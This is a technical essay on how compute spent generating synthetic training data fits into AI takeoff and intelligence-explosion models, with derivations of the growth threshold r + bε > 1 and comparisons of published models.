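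Reinforcement learning spends most of its chip time generating traces, so Ord's comparison is probably the closest thing in this literature to a measured return on generation compute. He combines it with earlier estimates that increasing inference compute 1,000-fold is worth as much as increasing training compute 100-fold. Together they imply that a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute is worth only about as much as doubling pretraining compute.

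A tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute added little to total training compute when reinforcement learning used far less than pretraining. Going from o1 to o3, for example, might have raised the total from 1.01 to 1.1 times the compute for pretraining. Once reinforcement learning uses as much compute as pretraining, another tenfold increase in reinforcement learning multiplies the total by 5.5.

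Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) advises caution about these slopes, which Ord read from a handful of points on a chart with no numbers on its horizontal axis. Better methods can also change the slopes. In one study at a much smaller scale, an improved algorithm had more than twice the slope of a standard one. Doubling the slope for reinforcement learning would bring it level with inference in Ord's comparison.

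### The 2026 measurement

The most recent estimate comes from Ruiloba Portilla (2026), in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*. He asked whether developers could use more inference to get around legal limits on training compute. He grouped public benchmark results by the models' estimated training compute, averaged the ten best scores at each level of token use, and found how many tokens each group needed to score 70% on the graduate-level science questions.

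Models in one group needed 111,300 tokens, while models with a tenth of the training compute needed 1.6 million. Ruiloba Portilla gives the difference as 1.4 OOM, but these token counts differ by a factor of 14.4, or 1.16 OOM. A difference of 1.4 OOM would require about 2.8 million tokens. His broad conclusion stands because both 1.4 and 1.16 fit the old rule of "somewhat more than 1 OOM", but a modeller who wants a number for c should use 1.16, since it follows from the token counts.

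Token counts also don't measure inference compute directly, because models with more training compute tend to be larger and use more operations per token. Under the Chinchilla rule, the best model size grows with the square root of training compute, so ten times the training compute means about 3.2 times the parameters and 3.2 times the operations per token. That would shrink the difference in inference compute from a factor of 14.4 to 4.6, or 0.66 OOM.

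Real models don't follow the rule closely. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b used nine times the training compute of gpt-oss-20b but has only 1.4 times as many active parameters. With that ratio, the difference would be about one order of magnitude.

The table shows what each estimate of c implies for the two formulas above.

| Estimate | c | Training's share | Output after doubling all compute |
|---|---|---|---|
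| Ruiloba Portilla's token counts, converted to operations by the Chinchilla rule | 0.66 | 40% | 3.2 times |
| Epoch AI's simplification | 1 | 50% | 4 times |
| Ruiloba Portilla's token counts, unconverted | 1.16 | 54% | 4.5 times |
| Ruiloba Portilla's stated figure | 1.4 | 58% | 5.3 times |
| Earlier estimates cited by Ord | 1.5 | 60% | 5.7 times |
| Implied by Ho and Berg | 2 to 2.6 | 67–72% | 8 to 12 times |

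The best split barely changes from row to row, but the gain from doubling compute varies almost fourfold. A forecast that depends on increasing returns therefore needs a much better estimate of c than a developer needs to set a budget.

A single value of c also hides large differences between tasks. Ruiloba Portilla found that the larger gpt-oss model gained about five times as much from each additional token as the smaller one on a scientific programming benchmark, but the smaller model gained more on a customer-service benchmark. Performance levelled off at some number of tokens in every period he examined. His data leave out repeated sampling with filtering, which is how developers generate much of their training data.

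Developers can prepare for heavy sampling when they choose a model's size. In *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026) used 106 small models to fit a formula that predicts performance from the number of parameters, training tokens and attempts per question. With a fixed inference budget, a model half the size can make twice as many attempts. Under the formula, the best choice was a much smaller model trained on far more than 20 tokens per parameter, and the researchers confirmed this by training such models.

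A developer planning to generate a lot of data has the same reason to overtrain, provided a verifier can find the successful attempts. The evidence comes from models with fewer than a billion parameters on fairly simple tasks, so the best ratio for a frontier model could be quite different.

### Paying once or paying for every query

All these measurements compare ways of answering the current question. A model that thinks for ten times longer gives a better answer, but it has to repeat that thinking for the next user. With generated data, the model does the thinking once and the developer trains the result into the weights, where every later query can use it. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026) calls this amortized inference, a term from cognitive science for doing a long computation once and reusing the answer.

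Whether this saves compute depends on how often people use the model. *Inference-Time Distillation* (2025) gives the break-even point for a similar case, in which a cheap model learns from examples that an expensive one has produced:

break-even number of queries = one-off cost / (old cost per query − new cost per query)

In the earlier example, generating a million filtered traces and training on them took 1.4 × 10^22 operations. The model uses 2 × 10^11 operations for each token it writes. Suppose it used to need 10,000 tokens to answer a certain kind of question and now needs only 1,000.

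- The old answer took 10,000 × 2 × 10^11 = 2 × 10^15 operations.
- The new answer takes 2 × 10^14, which saves 1.8 × 10^15 per query.
- The outlay pays for itself after 1.4 × 10^22 / 1.8 × 10^15, or about 7.8 million queries.

For a large developer, 7.8 million queries is very few. At 10,000 tokens each, they come to 7.8 × 10^10 tokens, which OpenAI could generate in about 11 minutes at the capacity that Chan and colleagues estimate. The break-even point comes even sooner when measured in chip time, because all of the compute saved is inference, which uses chips less efficiently than training, while part of the compute used up front is training. The developer can also reuse the dataset for the next model. Training on it takes another 6 × 10^21 operations, which about 3.3 million queries would save.

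The calculation assumes that all the short answers are as good as the long ones were. If only a share s of them are, and the model has to start again with 10,000 tokens whenever a short answer fails, the average saving is 10,000s − 1,000 tokens per query. The break-even point rises to 17.5 million queries if half the short answers are good enough. If only a tenth are, the average saving is zero, so the developer never recovers the compute it used up front.

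How much of the benefit of extra thinking transfers seems to depend on how much of the thinking is repetitive. In *Reason Wide, Not Deep* (2026), a coding agent read records of ordinary attempts at a set of tasks and wrote about a hundred lines of advice for later attempts. With the advice, models recovered most, and sometimes all, of the benefit of an expensive reasoning mode while writing 2.7 to 6 times fewer tokens. The advice cost a few dollars to produce.

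The experiment stored the gain in text rather than in weights. It covered only two models and four kinds of task, and performance fell in one case. But it suggests that reasoning models use many of their tokens to work out the same procedures repeatedly. A developer could store much less of a new mathematical proof in advance.

Progress on a fixed test gives some idea of how large the savings can be. Epoch AI reports that in April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to solve roughly 27% of FrontierMath, a benchmark of difficult maths problems. By December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million. The cost fell only threefold because GPT-5.2's tokens were more expensive. The models differ in many ways, so generated data can't account for all of the savings. Epoch AI also warns that models distilled from larger ones tend to be brittle and to do better on benchmarks than on other tasks.

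At exchange rates of 1.16 to 1.4 OOM of tokens per OOM of training compute, a model that needs a tenth of the tokens performs roughly as if it had been trained with five to seven times as much compute. In the worked example, that gain would take 1.4 × 10^22 operations, a tiny fraction of a frontier training run. It would apply only to the kind of question in the dataset, and only if the whole gain transferred.

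In Erdil's calculation and in the production function, a developer moves along a fixed curve, trading one kind of compute for the other at the same performance. Successful training on generated data shifts the curve, since the new model does better at every level of inference compute. If the new model can still use 10,000 reasoning tokens when a problem requires them, it may solve problems the old model couldn't and generate the traces for another round of training. An exchange rate measured on existing models can't show whether the second shift would be as large as the first.

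## Do existing takeoff models already count this compute?

If a takeoff model already has an input that covers generation compute, adding a new term would count the same chips twice. It's hard to tell whether a model has one, because modellers divide up a developer's compute in different ways and say little about data. Four of the best-known models have no variable for generated data, but each has at least one place where the compute that produces it could be counted.

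### Models that follow spending on chips

Tom Davidson built the Full Takeoff Model for a 2023 report published by the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. He wanted to know how long it would take to get from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that could automate all of them, and his median answer was about three years. He splits training compute into the money a developer spends and the number of operations each dollar buys:

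effective compute in the largest training run = software × operations per dollar × dollars spent

Software improves through a version of the research law. According to *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, research effort comes from a CES function (for "constant elasticity of substitution"), a formula in which one number sets how easily one input can replace another. Let K be the chips that run AI researchers and E the chips that run experiments. In simplified form,

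growth rate of S = k × S^(−β) × F(human labour, S × K, E)^λ

Davidson counts experiments in physical operations, so software multiplies K but not E. He fitted the law to past spending and found that software doubled about 1.25 times for each doubling of cumulative research spending, which is close to the r of 1.2 that Forethought later used.

Generation compute could go in any of three places in this model, with different results:

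- **The training run.** A dollar spent on generating data then counts for exactly as much as a dollar spent on training.
- **AI research labour.** Better software makes the same chips more productive, but the benefit has to pass through the research law and its diminishing returns.
- **Experiments.** The chips contribute the same amount however capable the models become.

Davidson's model leaves out data and training environments, which he lists as a limitation. He thought that takeoff could be slower than the model predicts if good data takes a long time to produce, or faster if it doesn't. He also suggested measuring the distance to full automation so that a developer could cover it with either more compute or better data. His own forecast made takeoff about 30% longer than his simulations did, partly because of unmodelled work such as gathering data. He treated data differently from compute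 partly because the supply of high-quality data wasn't already doubling every one to three years. That was reasonable in 2023, before developers began generating trillions of tokens of text.

*GATE*, Epoch AI's 2025 model of the wider economy, has a simpler equation for software:

growth rate of S = θ × S^(−φ) × (research spending)^λ

Here θ sets the units and φ plays the same role as β. Another factor, omitted here, slows growth to zero as software approaches a ceiling. Research spending is a single sum of money, so the modeller doesn't have to track human labour, AI labour and experiments separately. In a second equation, the largest training run grows by the amount of effective compute the developer allocates to training.

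In a footnote, Epoch AI lists "synthetic data generation and training" among the phases of modern training, alongside pretraining and learning from human feedback. GATE therefore already includes generation compute in the training run, where each operation counts as much as a training operation.

That is a poor description of what generated data does. In Tramel's example of rephrased web pages, generated text cut the total compute needed to reach a given accuracy by a factor of about seven. GATE would count the remaining compute as training and would have to treat the saving as software progress, which only research spending can produce in the model. A developer that also counted its data-generating chips as research spending would count them twice.

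### Models of software alone

Forethought's 2025 model, by Davidson and Thomas Houlden, starts after AI has taken over all AI research and holds the number of chips constant. In the notation above, with L for the AI systems' research labour,

growth rate of S = a × (L^α × E^(1−α))^λ × S^(−β)

Labour L is proportional to S, and E never changes, so only better software can speed up research.

Davidson and Houlden define software as every source of AI progress other than additional compute, including data, algorithms, fine-tuning and techniques for reasoning at inference time. A million new reasoning traces and a new training algorithm therefore both count as software in their model. They list as a limitation that they don't model how AI systems improve software, for example whether they generate synthetic data or design algorithms. Instead, they extrapolate from how much research effort past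 improvements needed.

A reader objected that much of the recent progress had come from using up the text on the internet, and that AI researchers couldn't find another internet. Davidson replied that the failure to think carefully about data was "one of the biggest weaknesses of this model, and honestly of most thinking" about the intelligence explosion. He expected AI systems to get data as human researchers now do, for example by finding untapped sources, building virtual environments and writing out worked tasks. He wrote that they probably wouldn't have anything as easy to use as the internet, but that internet text is badly suited to teaching many practical tasks, so abundant AI labour might produce something better.

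In that reply, generating data counts as work done by AI researchers. This fits the equation well enough when the hard part is designing an environment or choosing problems, but less well when the developer already has a working method and the hard part is running it. Doubling the chips that run the method has no effect in the model, because compute enters only through experiments and the fixed stock of chips that run the AI researchers.

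The AI Futures Model, which Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and colleagues released in December 2025, has more detail about research and includes growth in compute. Its equation for software is

growth rate of S = S^(−β) × research taste × experiment throughput

Research taste is skill at choosing research directions and learning from experiments. Throughput is a constant elasticity of substitution (CES) function of coding labour and experiment compute. The modellers divide compute in fixed proportions among training, experiments and automated coders, so generating training data has no separate share.

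They say that the model implicitly makes data progress proportional to algorithmic progress. This means a developer can't run short of data while its algorithms keep improving, and easily generated data can't raise capability unless the algorithms improve too. Lifland thinks modelling data could shorten or lengthen timelines, but guesses it would lengthen them a little, at least where developers can't rely fully on synthetic data. In the first release, he moved his median date for the full automation of coding from the model's late 2030 to mid-2032, mainly because of possible data bottlenecks and unknown mistakes in the model.

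A 2026 update kept the assumption about data but changed how improvements take effect. The modellers now simulate the leading model's training run, because a developer has to train a model before benefiting from a new algorithm. This made the predicted takeoff somewhat slower. The same delay applies to generated data, which has no effect until a model has trained on it.

| Model | What drives software progress | Compute inputs | Where generation would go |
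|---|---|---|---|
| Full Takeoff Model | Human and AI research labour, experiments | Training, AI research labour, experiments | Any of the three |
| GATE | Total research spending | Training, inference for economic tasks | Training, according to a footnote |
| Davidson and Houlden | AI research labour, experiments | Experiments, fixed | Inside software, with no compute of its own |
| AI Futures Model | Research taste, coding labour, experiments | Training, experiments, automated coders | Inside software, in step with algorithms |

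A newer model by Cunningham and colleagues comes closer to having a data term. It treats data as a separate stock that raises capability directly, alongside training compute and algorithms. In the fullest version, better AI brings in more revenue, the revenue pays for more data, and the data makes the next model better. The strength of this loop is the percentage rise in revenue from a one percent rise in capability, multiplied by the percentage rise in capability from a one percent rise in data.

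But a developer can use its model to write training data on chips it already owns, without selling anything first. When Cunningham and colleagues study software progress alone, they hold the data stock fixed, which removes the data loop. They also found hardly any estimates of what AI companies spend on data, so outsiders can't yet say how strong the loop is.

### The case that a new term only relabels

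A sceptic can accept that these models handle data crudely and still see no need for another term. The sceptic's first argument is that writing reasoning traces and running experiments draw on the same budget, since both can use the same chips and the same research managers decide how to divide them. Cunningham and colleagues show that if a company minimises its costs, using 1% more of a research input raises research effort by 1% multiplied by that input's share of spending. For example, buying 1% more of an input that takes 10% of the budget raises research effort by 0.1%.

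Suppose a company spends 50% of its research budget on experiments and 10% on generating training data, and triples both every year. Their combined contribution to the growth of research effort is the same whether a modeller counts them separately or as one input with a 60% share. Separating them matters only if they grow at different rates, and even then the modeller could keep the single input and correct its average growth rate.

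Some of this compute may already be in the data that modellers use. By one estimate, OpenAI spent 90% of its 2024 research compute on experiments, defined as training that didn't directly affect the weights of a released product. Cunningham and colleagues point out that nobody outside the company knows what the 90% consists of. Experiments and data generation are also hard to separate in practice, since a trial run of reinforcement learning consists mostly of generating traces.

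The sceptic next argues that S already includes the benefits of generated data, because S as usually measured includes improvements in data. Any forecast that extrapolates past software progress therefore also extrapolates the past contribution of generated data.

The sceptic's third argument concerns distillation. Suppose a developer trains a large model with 10^26 operations, then uses its outputs to train a small one with 10^25. The small model performs as well as one that would have taken 6 × 10^25 operations with the old methods. If we count only the small model's training compute, software seems to have become six times more efficient. But the developer has used at least 1.1 × 10^26 operations in total, and the small model is still weaker than the large one. The apparent gain comes from compute used on the large model, and the most capable model hasn't improved. A new data term would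 count that compute a second time.

I find the third argument convincing for most distillation, including when companies train on the outputs of other developers' models. It is weaker when a model's filtered outputs train a better successor, as happened in expert iteration. The original model's training compute can't explain an ability that model lacked. The extra ability came from the search and filtering, so the gain has not already been counted elsewhere.

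### One budget, different responses

The shared-budget argument covers what happens when a company buys more of an input. A takeoff model must also account for what happens when the company's AI improves on a fixed budget. Two inputs with equal shares of spending can respond very differently to that improvement.

A more capable AI might design a better experiment, but an experiment that trains a model at a tenth of the scale of the latest release still takes just as many operations to run. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu measure experiment compute by the number of near-frontier training runs it could support. They note that better algorithms don't change this number, because such algorithms improve the experiments and the frontier run by the same proportion.

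Generation could respond quite differently, since a model that passes the verifier more often needs less compute for each kept token. The size of this response has to be measured, but putting generation into E sets it to zero.

The estimates that Cunningham and colleagues collect allow a rough calculation of how much this could matter. They model AI's contribution to research as inference compute multiplied by capability to the power γ. A 1% increase in capability then raises research effort by about γ% times the share of research spending that goes on running AI systems. When they measure capability by the Epoch Capabilities Index, the 2023 trade-offs between training and inference imply a γ of 0.15 to 0.3.

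Suppose, purely for illustration, that generating data takes 20% of research spending.

- If a modeller counts it as experiments, it adds nothing to the response.
- If the modeller counts it as AI labour, each one-point gain on the index raises research effort by an extra 0.2 × 0.15 to 0.2 × 0.3, or 3% to 6%.

They estimate the present response at 9% per point. Progress would sustain its own acceleration at 15%. The choice of category could therefore close between half and all of the gap, so a modeller can't treat it as mere bookkeeping. This doesn't show that AI progress is close to the threshold, because the 20% is an invented figure and generating data isn't really research labour.

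Recent theory hasn't settled this question. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates two benefits of better technology: more research output per chip and a smaller share of tasks that only people can do. But its model covers only AI replacing human thinking, and the paper leaves a full accounting of compute's roles in AI research to future work.

### If experiments hold everything else back

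The category matters most if AI labour can't make up for a shortage of experiments. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* presents the sceptic's argument. AI researchers could make each experiment more informative, but once they had fully optimised their experiments, they would still need more of them to find harder ideas. With a fixed number of chips, progress would slow.

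The table quantifies this with a CES function that gives AI labour and experiment compute equal weight. It shows research effort relative to its starting level when AI labour increases and experiment compute stays fixed. The elasticity of substitution measures how readily labour can replace experiments.

| Elasticity of substitution | 10 times the labour | 100 times | 1,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|
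| 0.5 (complements) | 1.8 | 1.98 | 2.0 |
| 1 (in between) | 3.2 | 10 | 32 |
| 2 (substitutes) | 4.3 | 30 | 266 |

In the first row, no amount of labour can more than double research effort. Whitfill and Wu derive what each case requires for a software intelligence explosion. With β and λ as in the research law, the conditions are:

- **Substitutes:** λ must be larger than β.
- **In between:** λ multiplied by labour's weight in the function must be larger than β.
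- **Complements:** β must be negative.

A negative β would mean that ideas get easier to find as software improves. A constant number of human researchers could then produce an explosion without AI, which Whitfill and Wu think is fairly implausible. So if labour and experiments are complements, fixed experiment compute halts the loop.

The two opposite estimates come from the same 27 observations of company spending. Computing became much cheaper relative to wages between 2014 and 2024, and companies responded by spending a larger share of their research budgets on it. This suggests that compute can replace labour, and the estimated elasticity is 2.58. But frontier models grew so quickly that the price of a near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages. Companies still spent a larger share of their budgets on these experiments, as we would expect if labour couldn't replace them. Using the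 price of experiments instead of the price of computing gives an elasticity of −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and an elasticity of zero would mean that extra labour achieves nothing without extra experiments.

Neither estimate is reliable, because Whitfill and Wu had no direct data on research compute. They assumed that it was one-third of training compute at every company in every year, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. The exact fraction matters little, since a constant ratio drops out of the calculation, but both estimates could be wrong if the ratio changed over time. The second is especially sensitive to this assumption, because a constant ratio means that each company could run the same number of near-frontier experiments every year. In their newer work with Cunningham, they describe the findings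 as inconclusive.

The AI Futures modellers took a middle position, treating labour and experiments as slight complements. Their 90% interval for how much unlimited coding labour would speed up research is still wide, from twofold to about 200-fold. The limit on speedup from coding labour doesn't apply to research taste, which multiplies throughput separately from the CES function. Better taste makes each experiment more valuable, however few there are, and progress can accelerate through taste alone if taste improves quickly enough. This happened in 38% of simulations with Lifland's parameters.

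Generation compute also could be placed inside the function or outside it. Suppose that labour and experiments are strong complements and the number of chips is fixed. If generation counts as experiments or AI labour, the loop stops when research does. If generated data instead raises effective compute directly, a developer can run an existing recipe with each new model and get a better one without any new discovery. Progress could then continue after research had stalled, if better models produced enough additional useful data to offset diminishing returns. The choice matters less if AI labour can easily substitute for experiments, because AI labour can then drive progress by itself.

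Generating training data probably depends partly on experiments, but the two are still separate inputs. NVIDIA tested its generated questions on a related model before relying on them, and a developer whose verifier can no longer distinguish good traces from bad needs to find a better one. It seems plausible to me that a fixed recipe for generating data would work for a few generations of models and then gradually stop working.

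A developer that needs more experiments could also move chips to them from data generation. If generation and experiments used equal amounts of compute, shutting down generation would double the experiments. In the first row of the table, that would raise the ceiling on research effort from 2 to 4. The developer could do this only once, and the next model would have no newly generated data to train on.

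## How could the term be written into the equations, and when does it create a new loop?

Suppose a developer sets aside a fixed number of chips to generate training data. These chips can raise capability once, relieve a shortage in research, or make progress accelerate, depending on where a modeller puts this generation compute (G) in the equations.

| Where G goes | Equation | Effect of a constant G |
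|---|---|---|
| Training compute | A = S(C + θG) | A one-off rise in effective compute |
| Research effort | growth rate of S = k × S^(−β) × F(L, E, G)^λ | Faster research, until G runs short |
| A data stock | A = S × C × D^b, where D rises by ηG × A^ε per unit of time | A new feedback loop if b and ε are both above zero |

### Generation as extra training compute

The simplest method is to convert generation compute into an equivalent amount of training compute and add it to the actual training compute. The conversion rate θ is the number of training operations that one generation operation replaces. GATE in effect sets θ to 1. In Tramel's example of rephrased web pages, 1.4 × 10^20 generation operations replaced 7.5 × 10^21 training operations, which makes θ about 54.

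If C and G are both constant, so is C + θG, and effective compute rises only when software improves. Adding the data-generating chips multiplies A by 1 + θG/C. If θ = 1 and G = C, A doubles. Research effort scales as A^μ, so with μ = 0.3, this doubling makes research 23% faster. But the growth rate of S still varies as S^(μ−β), and progress still accelerates only if r is above 1.

A constant θ can't hold over a wide range. If only the sum C + θG matters, a developer does best by putting every chip into whichever use adds more to that sum per operation. At θ = 54, the developer would use every chip to generate data and none to train a model on it.

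### Generation as a research input

Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* also includes data in the software loop. A modeller who takes this view can add G as an input to research effort, alongside labour (L) and experiments (E).

If research effort is a product of the inputs, each raised to a power, a constant G changes only the constant k. The threshold doesn't move unless the modeller gives G some of labour's weight. In Forethought's median case, labour has half the weight in research effort and r is 1.2. Moving a tenth of the total weight from labour to generation cuts μ from 0.3 to 0.24 and r to 0.96. Because the modeller has assumed that better AI does nothing for generation, adding this input takes r below the threshold of 1, and the model no longer produces an explosion.

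If the inputs are strong complements, a fixed G can also hold research back. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, unlimited AI labour could at most double research effort when experiments were the only other input. With generation as a third input of equal weight, the formula becomes

research effort = 3 / (1/L + 1/E + 1/G)

where each input starts at 1. Unlimited labour now raises effort to only 3/2, or 1.5 times its starting level. Doubling G would bring the ceiling back to 2.

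*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* models research that needs both efficiency (output per chip) and capability (the share of tasks that AI can do). Each has its own returns, and the lower of the two determines whether progress accelerates, so high returns to capability can't make up for low returns to efficiency. The central estimates of these returns are 1.07 for efficiency (95% interval 0.45 to 2.52) and 3.45 for capability (95% interval 0.60 to 8.22). An explosion occurs in 49% of the simulations.

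If generated data worked like this, a strong software loop couldn't compensate for a weak data loop. That may describe a developer whose researchers can't make progress without new data, but not one that only needs to run an existing recipe.

Running a recipe is also easier to divide into parallel tasks than research is. Phil Trammell argues in a July 2026 report, listed in Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, that the difficulty of dividing, coordinating and recombining work could cap the progress of millions of virtual researchers. Attempts at separate maths problems need very little coordination, but putting G inside research effort applies the same penalty for parallel work to G as to the rest of that effort.

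### Generation as a flow into a data stock

The third treatment lets generated data accumulate. It is an illustrative model assembled here from standard parts: a power function for capability, an equation for a growing stock, and the research law. The first two parts are

A = S × C × D^b

rate of increase of D = ηG × A^ε

D is the quality-weighted stock of generated data, and η converts chip time into data. The data return b measures how strongly effective compute responds to that stock. At b = 0.4, doubling the data raises effective compute by 32%. The yield response ε measures how much more useful data the same chips produce as the model improves. At ε = 0.5, a model with four times the effective compute produces twice as much. S now has to exclude the benefit of generated data, since D^b already includes it.

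Start with a developer that has stopped improving its software, so that S, C and G are all constant. Substituting the formula for A into the second equation gives

rate of increase of D = ηG × (S × C)^ε × D^(bε)

Everything except the last factor is constant, so D rises at a rate proportional to D^(bε). Its percentage growth rate is proportional to D^(bε−1), and there are three possibilities:

- **bε below 1:** the percentage growth rate falls as data accumulates. D eventually grows as a power of time, t^(1/(1−bε)).
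- **bε equal to 1:** the percentage growth rate is constant, so D grows exponentially.
- **bε above 1:** the percentage growth rate rises, and D reaches infinity on a finite date if we take the equation literally.

With b = 0.4 and ε = 1, D grows as t^1.67 and effective compute as t^0.67, so running the process eight times as long multiplies effective compute by four. With ε = 0, D grows only linearly, so the same increase in time multiplies effective compute by 2.3.

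*From AGI to ASI* (2026) raises the possibility of "recursive improvement purely through improving training data". In this model, any positive ε allows such improvement, but explosive growth from data alone requires a much larger ε. At b = 0.4, ε would have to exceed 2.5, which means that doubling effective compute would have to make each chip produce at least 5.7 times as much useful data.

### Joining data to the research law

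Now let AI researchers improve the software as well:

growth rate of S = k × A^μ × S^(−β)

We can find the threshold by looking for a path on which A, S and D grow at constant percentage rates gA, gS and gD.

1. For gS to stay constant, A^μ has to grow as fast as S^β. That means μ × gA = β × gS, so gS = r × gA.
2. For gD to stay constant, the flow of new data has to grow as fast as the stock, so gD = ε × gA.
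3. With C fixed, A = S × C × D^b gives gA = gS + b × gD.

Putting the first two results into the third gives

gA = (r + bε) × gA

Steady growth is therefore possible only if r + bε = 1. A one percent rise in effective compute eventually leads to a further r percent through research and bε percent through data. Progress accelerates if these add up to more than one percent, and the percentage growth rate falls towards zero if they add up to less.

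The two contributions add, so their sum can exceed 1 even if neither does. Take r = 0.7, which fizzles by itself, and b = 0.4. The sum is 0.7 when ε = 0, 0.9 when ε = 0.5 and 1.1 when ε = 1, so only the last case accelerates.

It's also possible to work out how quickly the pace changes. After an initial adjustment, each doubling of A multiplies its growth rate by

2^(β(r + bε − 1)/(1 + bβ))

The table applies this formula to the three cases. The first doubling again takes 30.4 days in every case, so the rows show only how the pace changes after that.

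| ε | r + bε | Days for doublings 1 to 5 (μ = 1) | Days to a 32-fold gain (μ = 1) | Days to a 32-fold gain (μ = 0.3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.7 | 30, 37, 44, 54, 65 | about 230 | about 180 |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 30, 32, 34, 37, 39 | about 175 | about 160 |
| 1 | 1.1 | 30, 29, 27, 25, 24 | about 135 | about 145 |

Without any data term, r = 0.7 and μ = 1 gave about 300 days. The top row is faster even without a data loop because the stock keeps growing at a steady absolute rate, which partly offsets the slowdown in software. At μ = 0.3, the three cases again differ little at first.

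### How this compares with published conditions

Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) give the closest general result in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*. They model the economy as a network of research sectors in which progress or automation in one sector makes research in the others more productive. Higher output also pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if these technological and economic loops together overcome diminishing returns. In their simulation, automating software research completely and other sectors by only 5% produces a singularity within six years.

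Cunningham and colleagues explain how to apply the test to any set of stocks that build on one another. The modeller writes down how much a one percent rise in each stock raises the absolute rate at which each stock increases. For software and data, the entries are:

| | 1% more S | 1% more D |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage change in the rate of increase of S | 1 − β + μ | bμ |
| Percentage change in the rate of increase of D | ε | bε |

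Growth accelerates if the largest eigenvalue of this matrix is above 1. An eigenvalue is a factor by which the matrix stretches some particular combination of its inputs, and the largest one measures the combined strength of the loops. It equals 1 when

(β − μ)(1 − bε) = bμε

which simplifies to r + bε = 1. With r = 0.7, μ = 0.3 and b = 0.4, the eigenvalue is 0.87 when ε = 0, 0.95 when ε = 0.5 and 1.05 when ε = 1. The data-stock condition is therefore a special case of the network condition, with generated data as a sector that needs chips but no researchers.

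Cunningham and colleagues also give a condition for their own fullest model, in which revenue pays for data and chips. If all the compute inputs are fixed and only data can grow, it reduces to

r + (response of revenue to capability) × (response of capability to data) > 1

This condition has the same form as r + bε > 1, with revenue's response to capability in place of ε. A developer could have both this revenue loop and the loop through ε, and their strengths would add. The paper lists a separate research sector for data among the extensions left for future work.

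*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) reaches a similar threshold in a different way, using a reproduction number like the one in the study of epidemics. This number is the boost that better AI gives to research, divided by the rate at which research gets harder. If it is above 1, small improvements amplify themselves. For software alone, it equals r.

Burtsev then shows that a group of research organisations that learn from each other can amplify improvements even if no member could do so alone. If we treat software and data as two members of such a group, the group's reproduction number is exactly r + bε. At r = 0.7 and bε = 0.4, the sum is 1.1, so improvements grow, although they would die out with software or data alone.

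*Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026) models a whole economy in which data makes machines better at the tasks they already do and extends the range of tasks they can do. The share of tasks done by people falls only as a power of time in the long run, but growth becomes explosive once capital accumulates too. Similarly, the data stock grows slowly by itself when bε is below 1 but can accelerate together with a second stock.

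### Faster growth without a new loop

If ε = 0, a better model produces no more useful data per chip than a worse one. Generated data still raises capability, but capability doesn't affect the flow of data, so there is no loop. The sum r + bε then equals r, however large b is.

Most developers are adding chips, so G is unlikely to stay constant. Suppose it grows at a steady rate gG because the developer buys more hardware. The flow of data then grows for two reasons, and the second step of the derivation becomes gD = gG + ε × gA. The steady growth rate of effective compute is

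gA = b × gG / (1 − r − bε)

If G doubles every year, with r = 0.7, b = 0.4 and training compute fixed, effective compute grows 2.5-fold a year when ε = 0 and 16-fold a year when ε = 0.5. Both cases are below the threshold, so the percentage growth rate would start to fall if the developer stopped adding chips. When ε = 1, the formula gives no steady rate, because growth accelerates even if G is constant.

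Adding chips therefore speeds up progress without changing the threshold that r + bε has to exceed. Burtsev finds the same for research compute, spending and staff in general, so rapid progress isn't evidence that a developer has crossed the threshold.

The length of a development cycle also limits how quickly acceleration can appear. In Burtsev's model, even extremely fast research can't multiply a small improvement by more than the reproduction number in each cycle. If that number is 1.1 and a cycle lasts three months, the improvement takes about seven cycles, or nearly two years, to double.

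Ord shows that if each cycle takes a fixed time, a process that would reach infinity in a continuous-time model can instead grow doubly exponentially, meaning its number of digits grows exponentially. For generated data with S fixed and bε above 1, the logarithm of effective compute would eventually be multiplied by about bε with every model generation.

### What if old data goes stale?

The stock of useful training data could shrink as well as grow, because old reasoning traces may not remain useful. *AutoDataBench* (2026) tests how well AI agents write training tasks for one designated model, and its scoring requires the tasks to fall within a certain range of difficulty for that model. As the model improves, tasks that used to be in that range become too easy.

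Even if the developer has to remake all its generated data for every new model, it can keep its human-written data. This matters because, according to the survey *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), models deteriorate when developers replace the original data with generated text but remain stable when they add generated text to it.

D is now proportional to what the current model can produce in one round, G × A^ε. Substituting this into the formula for capability gives

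A ∝ S × C × G^b × A^(bε)

Collecting the powers of A on the left, for bε below 1, gives

A ∝ (S × C × G^b)^(1/(1−bε))

For example, suppose b = 0.4, ε = 1, and a better algorithm doubles S. Effective compute doubles at first. The improved model then produces twice as much useful data, which raises effective compute by another 32%. With that increase, the model produces 32% more data, which raises effective compute by another 12%. The increases keep shrinking, and effective compute ends up at 3.2 times its original level.

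With C and G constant, A rises as S^(1/(1−bε)). Putting this into the research law gives

growth rate of S ∝ S^(μ/(1−bε) − β)

The exponent is positive if μ/(1−bε) is larger than β, which is the same as r + bε > 1. Remaking the data every time therefore doesn't change the threshold, and neither does having a fixed percentage of the stock go stale each year.

Stale data makes a bigger difference when research stalls. If traces stay useful, capability keeps rising as a power of time even with no new ideas. If the developer has to replace them and bε is below 1, capability settles at a fixed level after a few rounds, even with all the data-generating chips still running.

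### What if the returns fall?

The equations treat b and ε as constants, but both could fall. Extra traces might repeat what a model has already learned, or the remaining problems might be too hard even for a better model. A loop that starts above the threshold would then produce only a temporary acceleration.

If r = 0.7, ε = 1, and b starts at 0.4 and drops by 0.05 with each tenfold increase in the data stock, then r + bε starts at 1.1 and falls to 1 after the stock has grown a hundredfold. Growth in effective compute starts to slow before that, because a falling b also directly reduces the benefit of each new batch of data.

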